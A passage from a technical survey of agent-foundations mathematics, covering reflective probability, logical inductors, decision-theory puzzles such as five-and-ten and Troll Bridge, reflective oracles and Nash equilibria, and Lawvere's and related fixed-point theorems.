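R therefore implies that K is false. But P gives K probability 1, so it must give R probability 0, even though R is true of P. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* states this limitation, which came up in an attempt to avoid a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox.

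The liar paradox is Tarski's difficulty, and a tiny loss of precision removes it. Aَsecond difficulty is closer to Löb's: P satisfies the principle, but a reasoner using P cannot accept the general statement that it does. The same loss of precision does not remove this difficulty. A parent that reasons with P therefore cannot approve a successor on the grounds that the successor's probabilities are coherent and reflective. According to the *Walkthrough*, it was an open question whether a weaker but still useful principle could be both true of P and accepted by a reasoner using P.

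### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every provable statement. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this standard with one that an algorithm can meet.

Their reasoner revises its probabilities every day while a slow process lists theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The probability Pₙ(s) is the price, on day n, of a share that pays $1 if s is true, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices. A trader places orders each day according to a strategy that responds to past and present prices. It is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of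 Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, notes that this particular definition of efficiency is not crucial.

We value a trader's shares on a given day under every assignment of truth values consistent with basic logic and the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A **logical inductor** is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

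If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk a limited amount until the theorem appeared on the list, and would then gain 50 cents a day with no further risk. Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. The shares cost $5, and once "A or B" is on the list, they are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility.

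Prices of provable sentences also have to rise before the proofs appear. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only one input at a time, by running the program, and the runs soon become enormously long. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still easy to write down. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept falling below 95 cents as n grew, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 5 cents. That price must therefore approach $1, however long the proofs take to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction.

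### How the algorithm finds the prices

The traders' orders depend on the prices, and the prices must be set to account for those orders. Self-referential sentences make this circularity a problem. One such sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it at every price below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will trade no matter what the price is. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only traders whose orders vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

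The algorithm works in five steps.

1. It lists all efficient traders, limits what each can lose, and merges them into one large trader, giving less weight to those later in the list. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the merged trader does too.
2. For any proposed prices on day n, it works out the merged trader's orders. It then raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at $1 and $0.
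3. Only finitely many sentences are involved, so this adjustment is a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves some set of prices unchanged.
4. At those prices, the merged trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit, whatever turns out to be true.
5. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to these that the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain is then always below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

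Christiano and colleagues need one probability assignment that is coherent across infinitely many sentences. Here each day involves only finitely many sentences and allows a small error, so a computer can find suitable prices by brute-force search.

### What a logical inductor believes about itself

The prices are the output of an algorithm, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. For each day n, let Gₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(Gₙ) < 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Gₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. Someone with enough computing time can find out whether the price is below 80 cents, but it ends up so close that an efficient trader cannot tell, and Gₙ looks 80% likely to be true. Traders would buy if it looked likelier and sell if it looked less likely. In the 2013 result the uncertainty about P's value is infinitesimal, whereas here the error is an ordinary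 one that shrinks as the days pass.

The inductor also learns an approximate form of the reflection principle. If a sentence's price on day n is 70 cents, the inductor comes to give the statement "the price is between 60 and 80 cents" a probability near 1. If the price were 90 cents, it would give that statement a probability near 0. It can remain unsure only when the price is very close to 60 or 80 cents. As with provability induction, the theorem applies in the long run to sequences of sentences that are easy to generate, one for each day.

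Provability induction also applies to statements about consistency. Let f be any computable function, such as 2ⁿ, and suppose that on day n the inductor considers the sentence "no proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction". PA can prove each of these sentences by checking every case, so the probability that the inductor assigns to the day's sentence approaches 1 as n grows. This could help against CupodTrollBot. Whether DupocBot can prove within its limit that CupodTrollBot cooperates depends on an open question about short consistency proofs. An inductor does not need a short proof, and it will eventually expect CupodTrollBot to cooperate because a proof of some length exists for every k.

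An algorithm that presumed every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would also believe these statements. But a logical inductor also learns to assign low probability to the consistency of inconsistent theories from any list that is easy to generate, even when the shortest contradictions are very long. Its probability for the general statement "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that statement. Gödel's limit, a special case of Löb's, therefore still applies to the general claim but not to the individual cases.

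The inductor also trusts its later beliefs. If today's price were regularly lower than the price it expected later, a trader could buy now and sell later, so in the long run today's price matches the expected later price. A stronger theorem states, roughly, that

the probability now of s, given that the later probability of s is above p, is at least p.

For example, the inductor may currently give a conjecture a low probability, but its conditional probability for the conjecture is at least 95% given that it will later give the conjecture a probability above 95%.

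Self-referential sentences require an exception. Suppose s is equivalent to "the later price of s will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, s is false, so the inductor should not defer to it. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually around p. Conditional on the later price being exactly 50 cents, the inductor gives s a probability near 0. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, it gives s a probability of about 50%.

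This is a graded version of the inference that the parent facing the Löbian obstacle could not make, from "my successor will conclude that this act is safe" to "this act is safe". It covers only later prices of the same inductor and holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can bound how long an inductor takes to become nearly certain of a given theorem, because such a bound would let an algorithm decide what is provable. A parent deciding today about one successor therefore has no guarantee that its trust is already reliable.

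### Estimates for actions the agent never takes

An agent can have good beliefs about itself and still choose badly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoff from taking the $5 and from taking the $10, then chooses the action with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, it keeps taking the $5.

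One trader in a market could start with most of the money and bet that the payoff is 5 if the agent takes $5 and 0 if it takes $10. These bets are conditional, so each is cancelled if its condition turns out to be false. The trader is rich enough to determine the market's estimates, so the agent takes $5. The bet about the $5 is correct and the bet about the $10 is cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bets the next day.

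No efficient trader can exploit the false estimate, because a bet about the $10 pays out only if the agent takes the $10. The same problem appears in ordinary probability theory as a division by zero, which makes the chicken rule hard to extend to probabilities.

The estimate stays wrong because the agent never does anything that would test it. This failure doesn't require a liar sentence or a self-fulfilling proof, so it doesn't come from Tarski's theorem or Löb's, but Garrabrant regards the spurious proofs of proof-based agents as another form of the same problem. An agent with a logical inductor can still go wrong because of Löb's theorem in other problems, such as Troll Bridge.

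The rich trader is an artificial assumption, and Garrabrant's argument shows only that some logical inductors fail. One participant in the discussion of the post defends such worst-case examples because it is hard to analyse precisely how a logical inductor behaves, and expects the problems they reveal to correspond to real ones. Another comment points out that an inductor that gives proved statements probability 1 and always respects basic logic would solve this particular problem, where the payoffs are easy to prove, but the example is meant to stand for harder problems in which the agent has to learn the payoffs from experience. A further suggestion is to add traders who bet that every action has at least some minimum probability. That would not cost the rich trader anything, because its bet about the $10 loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10.

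### Random exploration and its cost

The agent can test its estimates by taking each action at random with a small probability ε. The rich trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the estimate improves. Garrabrant reports that the agent learns to take the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

Exploration risks disastrous actions, but Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill also gets a bonus of $100 times the probability its own inductor assigns to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105 a day. But the inductor cannot foresee when the agent will explore, so on any given day the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the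 $10, the predicted probability of its taking the $5 falls, and the bonus almost disappears.

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally capable opponent that tries to predict the agent and copy it. At first both may cooperate. When the agent defects at random, the opponent fails to predict this and still cooperates, so the agent earns a higher reward and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too.

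### Information the agent would rather not use

A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would solve this problem, because it would reward the agent on days when the agent explored by taking the $5, but Garrabrant's other obstacle would remain. Suppose that each day the agent learns a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the predictor does not know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets an extra $100 if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

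When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so the agent takes the $10. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0, which it can no longer affect, so it takes the $10 again. It gets $10 every day. If it took the $5 whenever the bit was 0, it would get $5 on half the days and $110 on the other half, an average of $57.50 a day.

Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. Someone who refuses to answer a question only when they have something to hide gives the secret away by refusing, so it can be worth refusing even when they have nothing to hide. Poker players face the same problem, since betting differently with a strong hand reveals it.

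Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the $5 whenever the bit is 0. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, so its way of deciding does not tile. Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing according to the agent's prior beliefs. But a logical inductor does not start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule, so it has no such prior to use. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty, which they call logical updatelessness, among the major open problems in decision theory.

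## Agents that predict each other with a randomizing oracle

A logical inductor learns to predict itself only in the long run. Even unlimited computing power does not guarantee that two agents can predict each other immediately. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other correctly. If the first plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. The first foresees that and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. If each player instead runs the other's code to predict it, neither finishes unless a random choice ends the regress, as it does for the grounded FairBot.

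*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why a halting oracle does not let two players predict each other. A player with such an oracle can predict any program that doesn't use one, but its opponent uses the oracle too. No oracle that gives definite answers can be right about every program that consults it, because someone can write a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite. A stronger oracle could predict programs that use the first one, but for the players to predict each other, each would need a stronger oracle than the other's.

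### An oracle that may randomize at the threshold

The oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues define answers questions about programs that can flip coins and call the same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. An oracle O is **reflective** if, for every M that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1,

- O answers yes if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p,
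- O answers no if that probability is below p,
- O may answer at random, with any probability of yes, if it is exactly p.

Separate calls are independent, even for the same question. A table listing the probability of "yes" for every question therefore describes an oracle completely.

A program can use O to find M's probability to any desired precision. It queries O about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the value to an interval of width 1/1024. A random answer doesn't cause an error, because the true value is then the boundary between the two halves, and both halves contain it.

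The program that tries to contradict the oracle is now

```
M():
    if O answers yes to "does M output 1 with probability above 1/2?", output 0
    otherwise, output 1
```

Let x be the probability that O answers yes, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x is above 1/2, O must answer yes, so x is 1 and 1 − x is 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is below 1/2, O must answer no, so x is 0 and 1 − x is 1, a contradiction.

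So x is 1/2, and M outputs 1 half the time. If M's query uses 0.8 instead, then 1 − x = 0.8, so the oracle answers yes 20% of the time and M outputs 1 with probability 80%. The probabilistic liar sentence also has a probability equal to its own threshold, but there the assignment P leaves its own exact value uncertain. With the oracle, the probability is exact and only the oracle's answer is random.

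No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle's table, even to within 1/4. If one could, an ordinary program could use it to estimate the oracle's probability of answering yes when asked whether that program outputs 1. The program could then output 0 if the estimate was at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Because the program's output would be certain, the oracle could not randomize and would have to answer correctly, so the estimate would be off by at least 1/2.

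### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof applies an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, the theorem that also yields the reflective probability assignment.

1. A candidate consists of two tables. The entry query(M, p) is the oracle's probability of answering yes, and eval(M) is a proposed probability that M outputs 1. All entries lie between 0 and 1, so the set of candidates is convex and compact.
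2. The map sends each candidate to a set of corrected candidates. In these, the new query(M, p) must be 1 if the old eval(M) is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. The new eval(M) must agree with M's first step. If M halts with output 0 or 1, the entry is that output. If M takes an ordinary step, the entry is the old eval of the program that starts from the resulting state. If M flips a coin or calls the oracle, the entry is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For oracle calls, these come from the old query table.
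4. Each new entry is either a fixed number or free to be anything from 0 to 1, so the set of corrections is non-empty and convex. Convexity requires randomization. If the oracle always had to give a definite answer, a tie would allow only 0 and 1 and nothing between them.
5. The graph is closed. If a sequence of values of eval(M) has a limit above p, the values themselves are eventually above p, so the corrected query entries are eventually 1, and so is their limit. If the limit is exactly p, every entry is acceptable.
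6. By Kakutani's theorem, some candidate is among its own corrections. Following M step by step shows that its eval(M) is the real probability whenever M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, so its query table is a reflective oracle.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. The agent chooses between actions 0 and 1. The program W(a) simulates the agent's world with its action replaced by a, and u(W(a)) is the resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that runs both simulations and outputs 1 with probability

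(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries O on whether that probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. It never runs E, so it always halts after a single query, even if its world contains other agents that query O about it. If there are more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs.

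In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's expected utility is y for heads and 1 − y for tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability y. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle's answers therefore make the first player choose heads if y is above 1/2 and tails if y is below 1/2, while the second player chooses tails if x is above 1/2 and heads if x is below 1/2. If x were above 1/2, the second player would choose tails, so the first would also choose tails and x would be 0, a contradiction. If x were below 1/2, both would choose heads and x would be 1, also a contradiction. So x is 1/2, and y must also be 1/2, since otherwise the first player's choice would be certain. Together the players act like the contrary program M, because the first copies the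 other's choice and the second reverses it.

In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability. In general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions correctly. For every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Fallenstein and colleagues also turn finite sets of questions into games. Suppose a set has n questions, and each program they concern calls the oracle at most B times, using only questions from the set. Then a game with n(2B + 1) players has Nash equilibria that give correct answers to all n questions.

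Classical game theory starts from an explicit list of players and lets them randomize. In this model, the other players are ordinary parts of the program W, and the randomness comes from the oracle. But someone still has to supply W(a), so the oracle does not determine how an agent should evaluate actions it will not take. The agent still defects against an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma because causal decision theory treats the copy's choice as fixed. *Reflective oracles and superationality* examines whether agents with such an oracle could do better than a Nash equilibrium.

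### Players who have to learn about each other

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who, unlike the agents above, do not know each other's code, in a game repeated forever. They proved in 1993 that if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and plays its best response to its beliefs, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The first condition, that beliefs contain a "grain of truth", is hard to meet. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might use. If one player's best response is missing from the other's list, we can add it, but this changes the other player's beliefs and best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Listing all computable strategies does not solve the problem, because the best response to a mixture of them may not be computable.

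Some small lists of strategies contain a best response to any mixture of their members. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such list consists of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, and defect permanently once anyone has defected. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve the problem for a much larger list, which includes every computable strategy, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their paper completes work that Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein began in a 2016 conference paper.

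Their list contains every strategy that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. Two features make it work.

- A program on the list can estimate the value of each action with the oracle's help. Estimates alone cannot reveal an exact tie, but one more question to the oracle compares two actions and breaks the tie. The best response is therefore on the list.
- Some programs may never halt, so they do not define a complete strategy. A stronger definition of the oracle deals with these by assigning the missing probability to the possible outputs. Every program then yields a strategy, and a single strategy on the list can represent uncertainty about all of them.

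If all players hold such beliefs in a computable repeated game, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, to any desired accuracy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player with fixed beliefs never gains by randomizing. The randomness again comes from the oracle's answers when the two actions are tied.

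This result is compatible with earlier theorems that seemed to exclude it. John Nachbar proved that no list can meet four conditions at once. One of them requires that, for every random strategy, the list contain a deterministic strategy that always takes an action the random one might take. The new list violates this condition by diagonalization. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and does the opposite, so it differs from every deterministic strategy in at least one round.

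Dean Foster and Peyton Young objected that if we add a small random amount to the payoffs, two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, and cannot learn to predict each other in games like matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their model does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can use programs that never halt to shift players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection within the model but makes the result depend heavily on how the oracle handles those programs.

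Players who do not know the game may avoid exploring because they believe exploration is too dangerous. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally under it for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1, even if the players did not know at first that the others existed.

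These strategies can also be limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer. The proof constructs partial oracles, where the k-th covers only the first k questions and uses probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. Kakutani's theorem gives no such procedure. The result is still not a practical algorithm, because a player can't tell how close its current guess is and so never knows when it is good enough to use.

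### Agents that also predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent's own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Choosing actions using this evidence is evidential decision theory. Unlike the agents in the 2015 paper, an agent that chooses this way can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent it recognizes as its copy.

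The agents also have a reason to take such similarities seriously before they see any evidence, because they give more prior probability to universes that short programs can describe. A program that uses the same agent twice can be shorter than one that contains two unrelated agents, so the prior gives more weight to universes whose agents are similar.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of other agents. These believed correlations match the real similarities between the agents only under further conditions, so the theorem does not guarantee that similar agents will cooperate.

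The paper shows that the agents can make these beliefs consistent by using either a reflective oracle or a new object, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a weighted mixture of the predictions of all programs that can query an oracle about the mixture itself. Each query has the form "given this history, does the next bit have a probability above p of being 1?" A reflective oracle assigns the missing probability of non-halting programs arbitrarily, but the inductor leaves it out.

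This has two drawbacks. All agents that use the inductor must share one prior. Each agent can also ask it only a limited number of questions per action, so the agent cannot plan optimally over an infinite future. An agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may never learn to act optimally, even by its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence for agents that plan further and further ahead as time passes.

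### Which oracle?

The main objection to these results is that many reflective oracles exist and the definition does not select one. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and output 1 exactly when the answer is yes. The oracle can make this probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Two drivers who only want to keep to the same side of the road may both keep left, both keep right or both choose at random, depending on the oracle. The definition leaves even more freedom in how the oracle treats non-halting programs. For any probability distribution over sequences, computable or not, some reflective oracle lets a program compute that distribution.

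The oracle therefore partly settles the coordination problem that the players were supposed to solve. If the two drivers consulted different oracles, one might keep left because its oracle has everyone keep left, while the other kept right. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends critically on a shared oracle and that this assumption is hard to justify. They suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for one agent that predicts itself, since no second agent has to use the same oracle.

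Another response is to add a rule for choosing among oracles. *MIRIx Stanford report* adapts trembling-hand equilibrium, which requires that the players' choices remain best when everyone has a tiny chance of making a mistake. The adapted rule adds a little noise to the oracle's answers. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, but the rule excludes it because A is better whenever the other player might choose A by mistake. The rule does not help the drivers, though, since it allows both keeping left and keeping right.

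Cooperative oracles are a more ambitious proposal, which Garrabrant developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Suppose two programs each cooperate if the oracle answers that the other cooperates with probability above 1/2. Löb's theorem makes two FairBots cooperate, but a reflective oracle can make these programs either cooperate or defect. The proposal is to choose an oracle whose outcome is Pareto optimal for the programs that refer to each other, meaning that no other outcome is better for one of them and worse for none. Pareto optimality for all programs would rule nothing out because, as *Cooperative oracles introduction* points out, for every program with some goal there is another with the opposite goal. The restriction also keeps an outsider who wants the two players to defect from influencing their game. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential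 oracles* notes that the existing results on cooperative oracles use a different setting from the usual results on reflective oracles.

Meulemans and colleagues remove the arbitrary treatment of non-halting programs, but they do not know whether their inductor is unique once the prior is fixed. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, raises the same problem for an oracle whose forecasts people act on. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, might cause the withdrawals that ruin it, while a forecast that it will survive might prevent them. Either forecast would be correct once announced, so the oracle's choice of forecast would determine whether the bank fails. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values, determined by lattice theory, instead of a single value. The outcome would still depend on how people decided to act on that report.

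## What the cases share and where they differ

If a program outputs 1 exactly when a reflective oracle predicts that it will, it may output 1 always, never or half the time, depending on the oracle. Two FairBots playing each other, however, must cooperate. Both cases involve a self-referential equation, but Löb's theorem determines the solution only for the FairBots. The table compares the main cases, and its third column gives the source of □p → p, the premise of Löb's theorem.

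| Case | Self-referential equation | Source of □p → p | Effect | What removes the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | p ↔ □p, where p is "both cooperate" | each program cooperates if it finds the proof | helps both | too low a limit on proof length |
| Five-and-ten agent | p ↔ □p, where p is "the agent takes $5" | the agent takes $5 if it finds the proof | loses $5 | the chicken rule, or checking for the best payoff first |
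| Troll Bridge | c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥), where c is "the agent crosses" | the agent's rule and the troll's rule together | loses a gain of 10 | no agreed remedy |
| Parent and successor | none | soundness, which the parent cannot prove | the parent rejects a safe successor | a weaker theory for the successor, the symbol κ, or probabilities |
| Reflective probability | G ↔ P(G) < 1/2 | does not appear | rules out exact self-knowledge | uncertainty about exact values |
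| Logical inductor | Gₙ ↔ Pₙ(Gₙ) < 0.8 | does not appear | no price is safe from a trader that switches abruptly at 80 cents | traders whose orders vary continuously |
| Reflective oracle | M outputs 1 ↔ the oracle denies that M probably outputs 1 | does not appear | rules out definite answers | random answers at the threshold |

### Where the premise comes from

If PA is sound, □p → p is true for every p, but PA proves □p → p only when it proves p. An agent that can prove □p → p without first having proved p must therefore rely on something other than general trust in proofs. FairBot and the five-and-ten agent rely on the code, which makes p true whenever the search finds a proof of p, whether or not p is good for the agent.

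In Troll Bridge, the premise concerns the sentence b, "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The premise follows from the agent's code and the troll's rule, not from the agent making b true by acting on a proof of it. The agent crosses if and only if PA proves that crossing yields +10, and crossing yields +10 if and only if PA is consistent. This gives the equation in the table, which the level-by-level method for modal agents can solve. At level 0 everything counts as provable, so PA counts as inconsistent and the agent crosses. The sentence "if the agent crosses, PA is consistent" is therefore false at level 0, so it does not count as provable at any higher level, and the agent does not cross there. The solution is c ↔ □⊥, so the agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent.

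The parent uses no self-referential equation of its own. It needs □p → p for every statement p that an act is safe, and no program's code supplies this, because a proof of safety does not make an act safe. The FairBots' case uses Löb's theorem directly, since □p → p is provable there and p is therefore provable too. The parent's case uses the contrapositive, since some acts have no proof of safety and □p → p is therefore not provable for them.

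The help and the harm are hard to separate by changing the logic. Graham Priest (2021) argues in the journal *Inference* that an axiom system for arithmetic should prove every instance of □p → p, since every instance is true. Some step in Löb's proof must then fail. Priest mainly suspects modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A, then B". Some systems of arithmetic without this rule prove every instance, along with every other truth of ordinary arithmetic. They are inconsistent, but they use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

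A parent that reasoned in such a system would have the principle it lacked. But the system proves both Gödel's sentence and its negation, so a proof that an act is safe might no longer rule out a proof that it is unsafe. Priest also reports that nobody knows whether these systems prove Henkin's sentence, so it is unknown whether two FairBots that searched for proofs in one of them would cooperate. Requiring high probability instead of proof involves a similar tradeoff. It removes the parent's obstacle but also the usual argument for cooperation, though Payor's lemma may replace that argument.

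### Two solutions or none

The equation p ↔ □p appears to have two solutions, but Löb's theorem excludes the one in which p is false. The probabilistic cases start with the opposite problem, since G ↔ P(G) < 1/2 would have no solution if P could take only the values 0 and 1. This results from the negation in the sentence, as in the liar paradox, and does not depend on the premise □p → p.

A negated self-reference does not always lead to a contradiction. Gödel's sentence and AntiBot avoid one because a sentence can be true without having a proof, or without having a short one. Similarly, reflective probability avoids one because the agent does not know its own probabilities exactly. A reflective oracle avoids one because it can answer at random.

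The last two approaches make the liar-like equations solvable, but they do not settle sentences that affirm themselves. Löb's theorem shows that Henkin's sentence is provable, while its counterparts for probabilities and oracles still have several solutions.

### Diagonal, topological and iterative fixed points

All the solutions are fixed points of some kind. Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, divides the relevant theorems into two clusters, one around Lawvere's theorem, which covers diagonal arguments, and one around Brouwer's. Garrabrant added a third cluster in 2018.

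- **Diagonal** theorems construct a fixed point by self-application, as in g(x) = f(x(x)). Garrabrant places the Löbian obstacle, cooperation through Löb's theorem, and quines here.
- **Topological** theorems, such as Brouwer's and Kakutani's, show that a fixed point exists without showing how to find it. There may be several, with no principled way to choose. Garrabrant places reflective probability, reflective oracles and logical inductors here.
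- **Iterative** theorems find a fixed point by applying a function repeatedly. An example is Banach's theorem for functions that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Garrabrant gives no example from agent foundations.

As we would expect from the division between the first two families, their cases differ in whether solutions are unique and computable. The equations of modal agents have one solution up to provable equivalence, and an algorithm can find it. There are many different reflective probabilities and oracles, and no algorithm can compute any of them. Logical inductors are a partial exception, because an algorithm can compute prices that are close enough to a fixed point.

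But the families classify the theorems used to build a solution, and one case can involve more than one. In reflective probability and reflective oracles, diagonalization creates the problem, through the sentence G and the contrary program M respectively, and Kakutani's theorem, which is topological, solves it. Classifying reflective probability only as topological therefore leaves out its connection to the liar paradox.

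Agent foundations also has examples of the iterative family. Suppose we guess that p is false at every level and substitute this guess into the right-hand side of p ↔ □p. The result is true at level 0 and false above it. Substituting that result makes levels 0 and 1 true, and each further round adds a level. The values converge to "true at every level", so the FairBots cooperate. Any other starting guess converges to the same values. If two guesses agree below level n, their results agree through level n, so each round brings them closer together, as Banach's theorem requires.

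The grounded FairBot is an even simpler example. If each of two copies cooperates with probability x, then

x = ε + (1 − ε)x.

With ε at 5%, a starting guess of 0 becomes 0.05, then 0.0975, and the distance to 1 shrinks by 5% each time. The equation's only solution is 1. Without the random choice that ends the simulation, ε would be 0 and the equation would be x = x, which every number satisfies.

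Löb's theorem itself has an iterative reading. Suppose □p → p is true at every level. At level 0, □p is true automatically, so p is true. This makes □p true at level 1, so p is true there too, and so on. Garrabrant's classification is therefore a useful guide to proofs, but it does not divide the puzzles into separate kinds.

### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 William Lawvere proved a theorem that covers most diagonal arguments. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) explains it with a table whose rows and columns have the same labels, where E(a, x) is the entry in row a and column x. Suppose every permitted function from labels to entries appears as a row. For any permitted function g from entries to entries, applying g to the diagonal gives h(x) = g(E(x, x)). This h is also a permitted function, so it is some row a. Then E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed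 point of g. If some permitted g has no fixed point, as when g swaps true and false, then no table can include every permitted function from labels to entries as a row.

Lawvere's theorem has two uses. It can show that a table is impossible, as in Cantor's proof that no list contains every subset of the natural numbers. It can also produce a fixed point from a table that exists. In the diagonal lemma, for example, the labels are formulas, and the entry in row A and column B is the sentence that applies A to B's code. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) notes how little structure the argument needs and lists applications from the halting problem to von Neumann's self-reproducing machines. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* quotes Lawvere's later remark that this "very simple algebra" had demystified the results of Gödel and Tarski.

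The theorem explains why so many arguments have the same outline, but not why a suitable table exists in a given case, which is usually the harder part. If all functions between ordinary sets are permitted, the table exists only when there is a single possible entry. Examples with more than one possible entry have to restrict the functions, for instance to those a program can compute or a formula can express. Arithmetic also needs codes for formulas and a formula for substitution. We cannot simply treat equivalent formulas as the same label, because they have different codes, and a statement that is true of one code may be false of the other.

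Higuchi adds that Gödel's second theorem does not follow just by choosing a different g. The second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, so Löb's theorem also needs more than diagonalization. The diagonal lemma applies to Rosser's provability formula but Löb's theorem does not, which confirms this. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives "Löb's paradox" from Lawvere's scheme, but this is Curry's paradox about truth, not Löb's theorem about provability.

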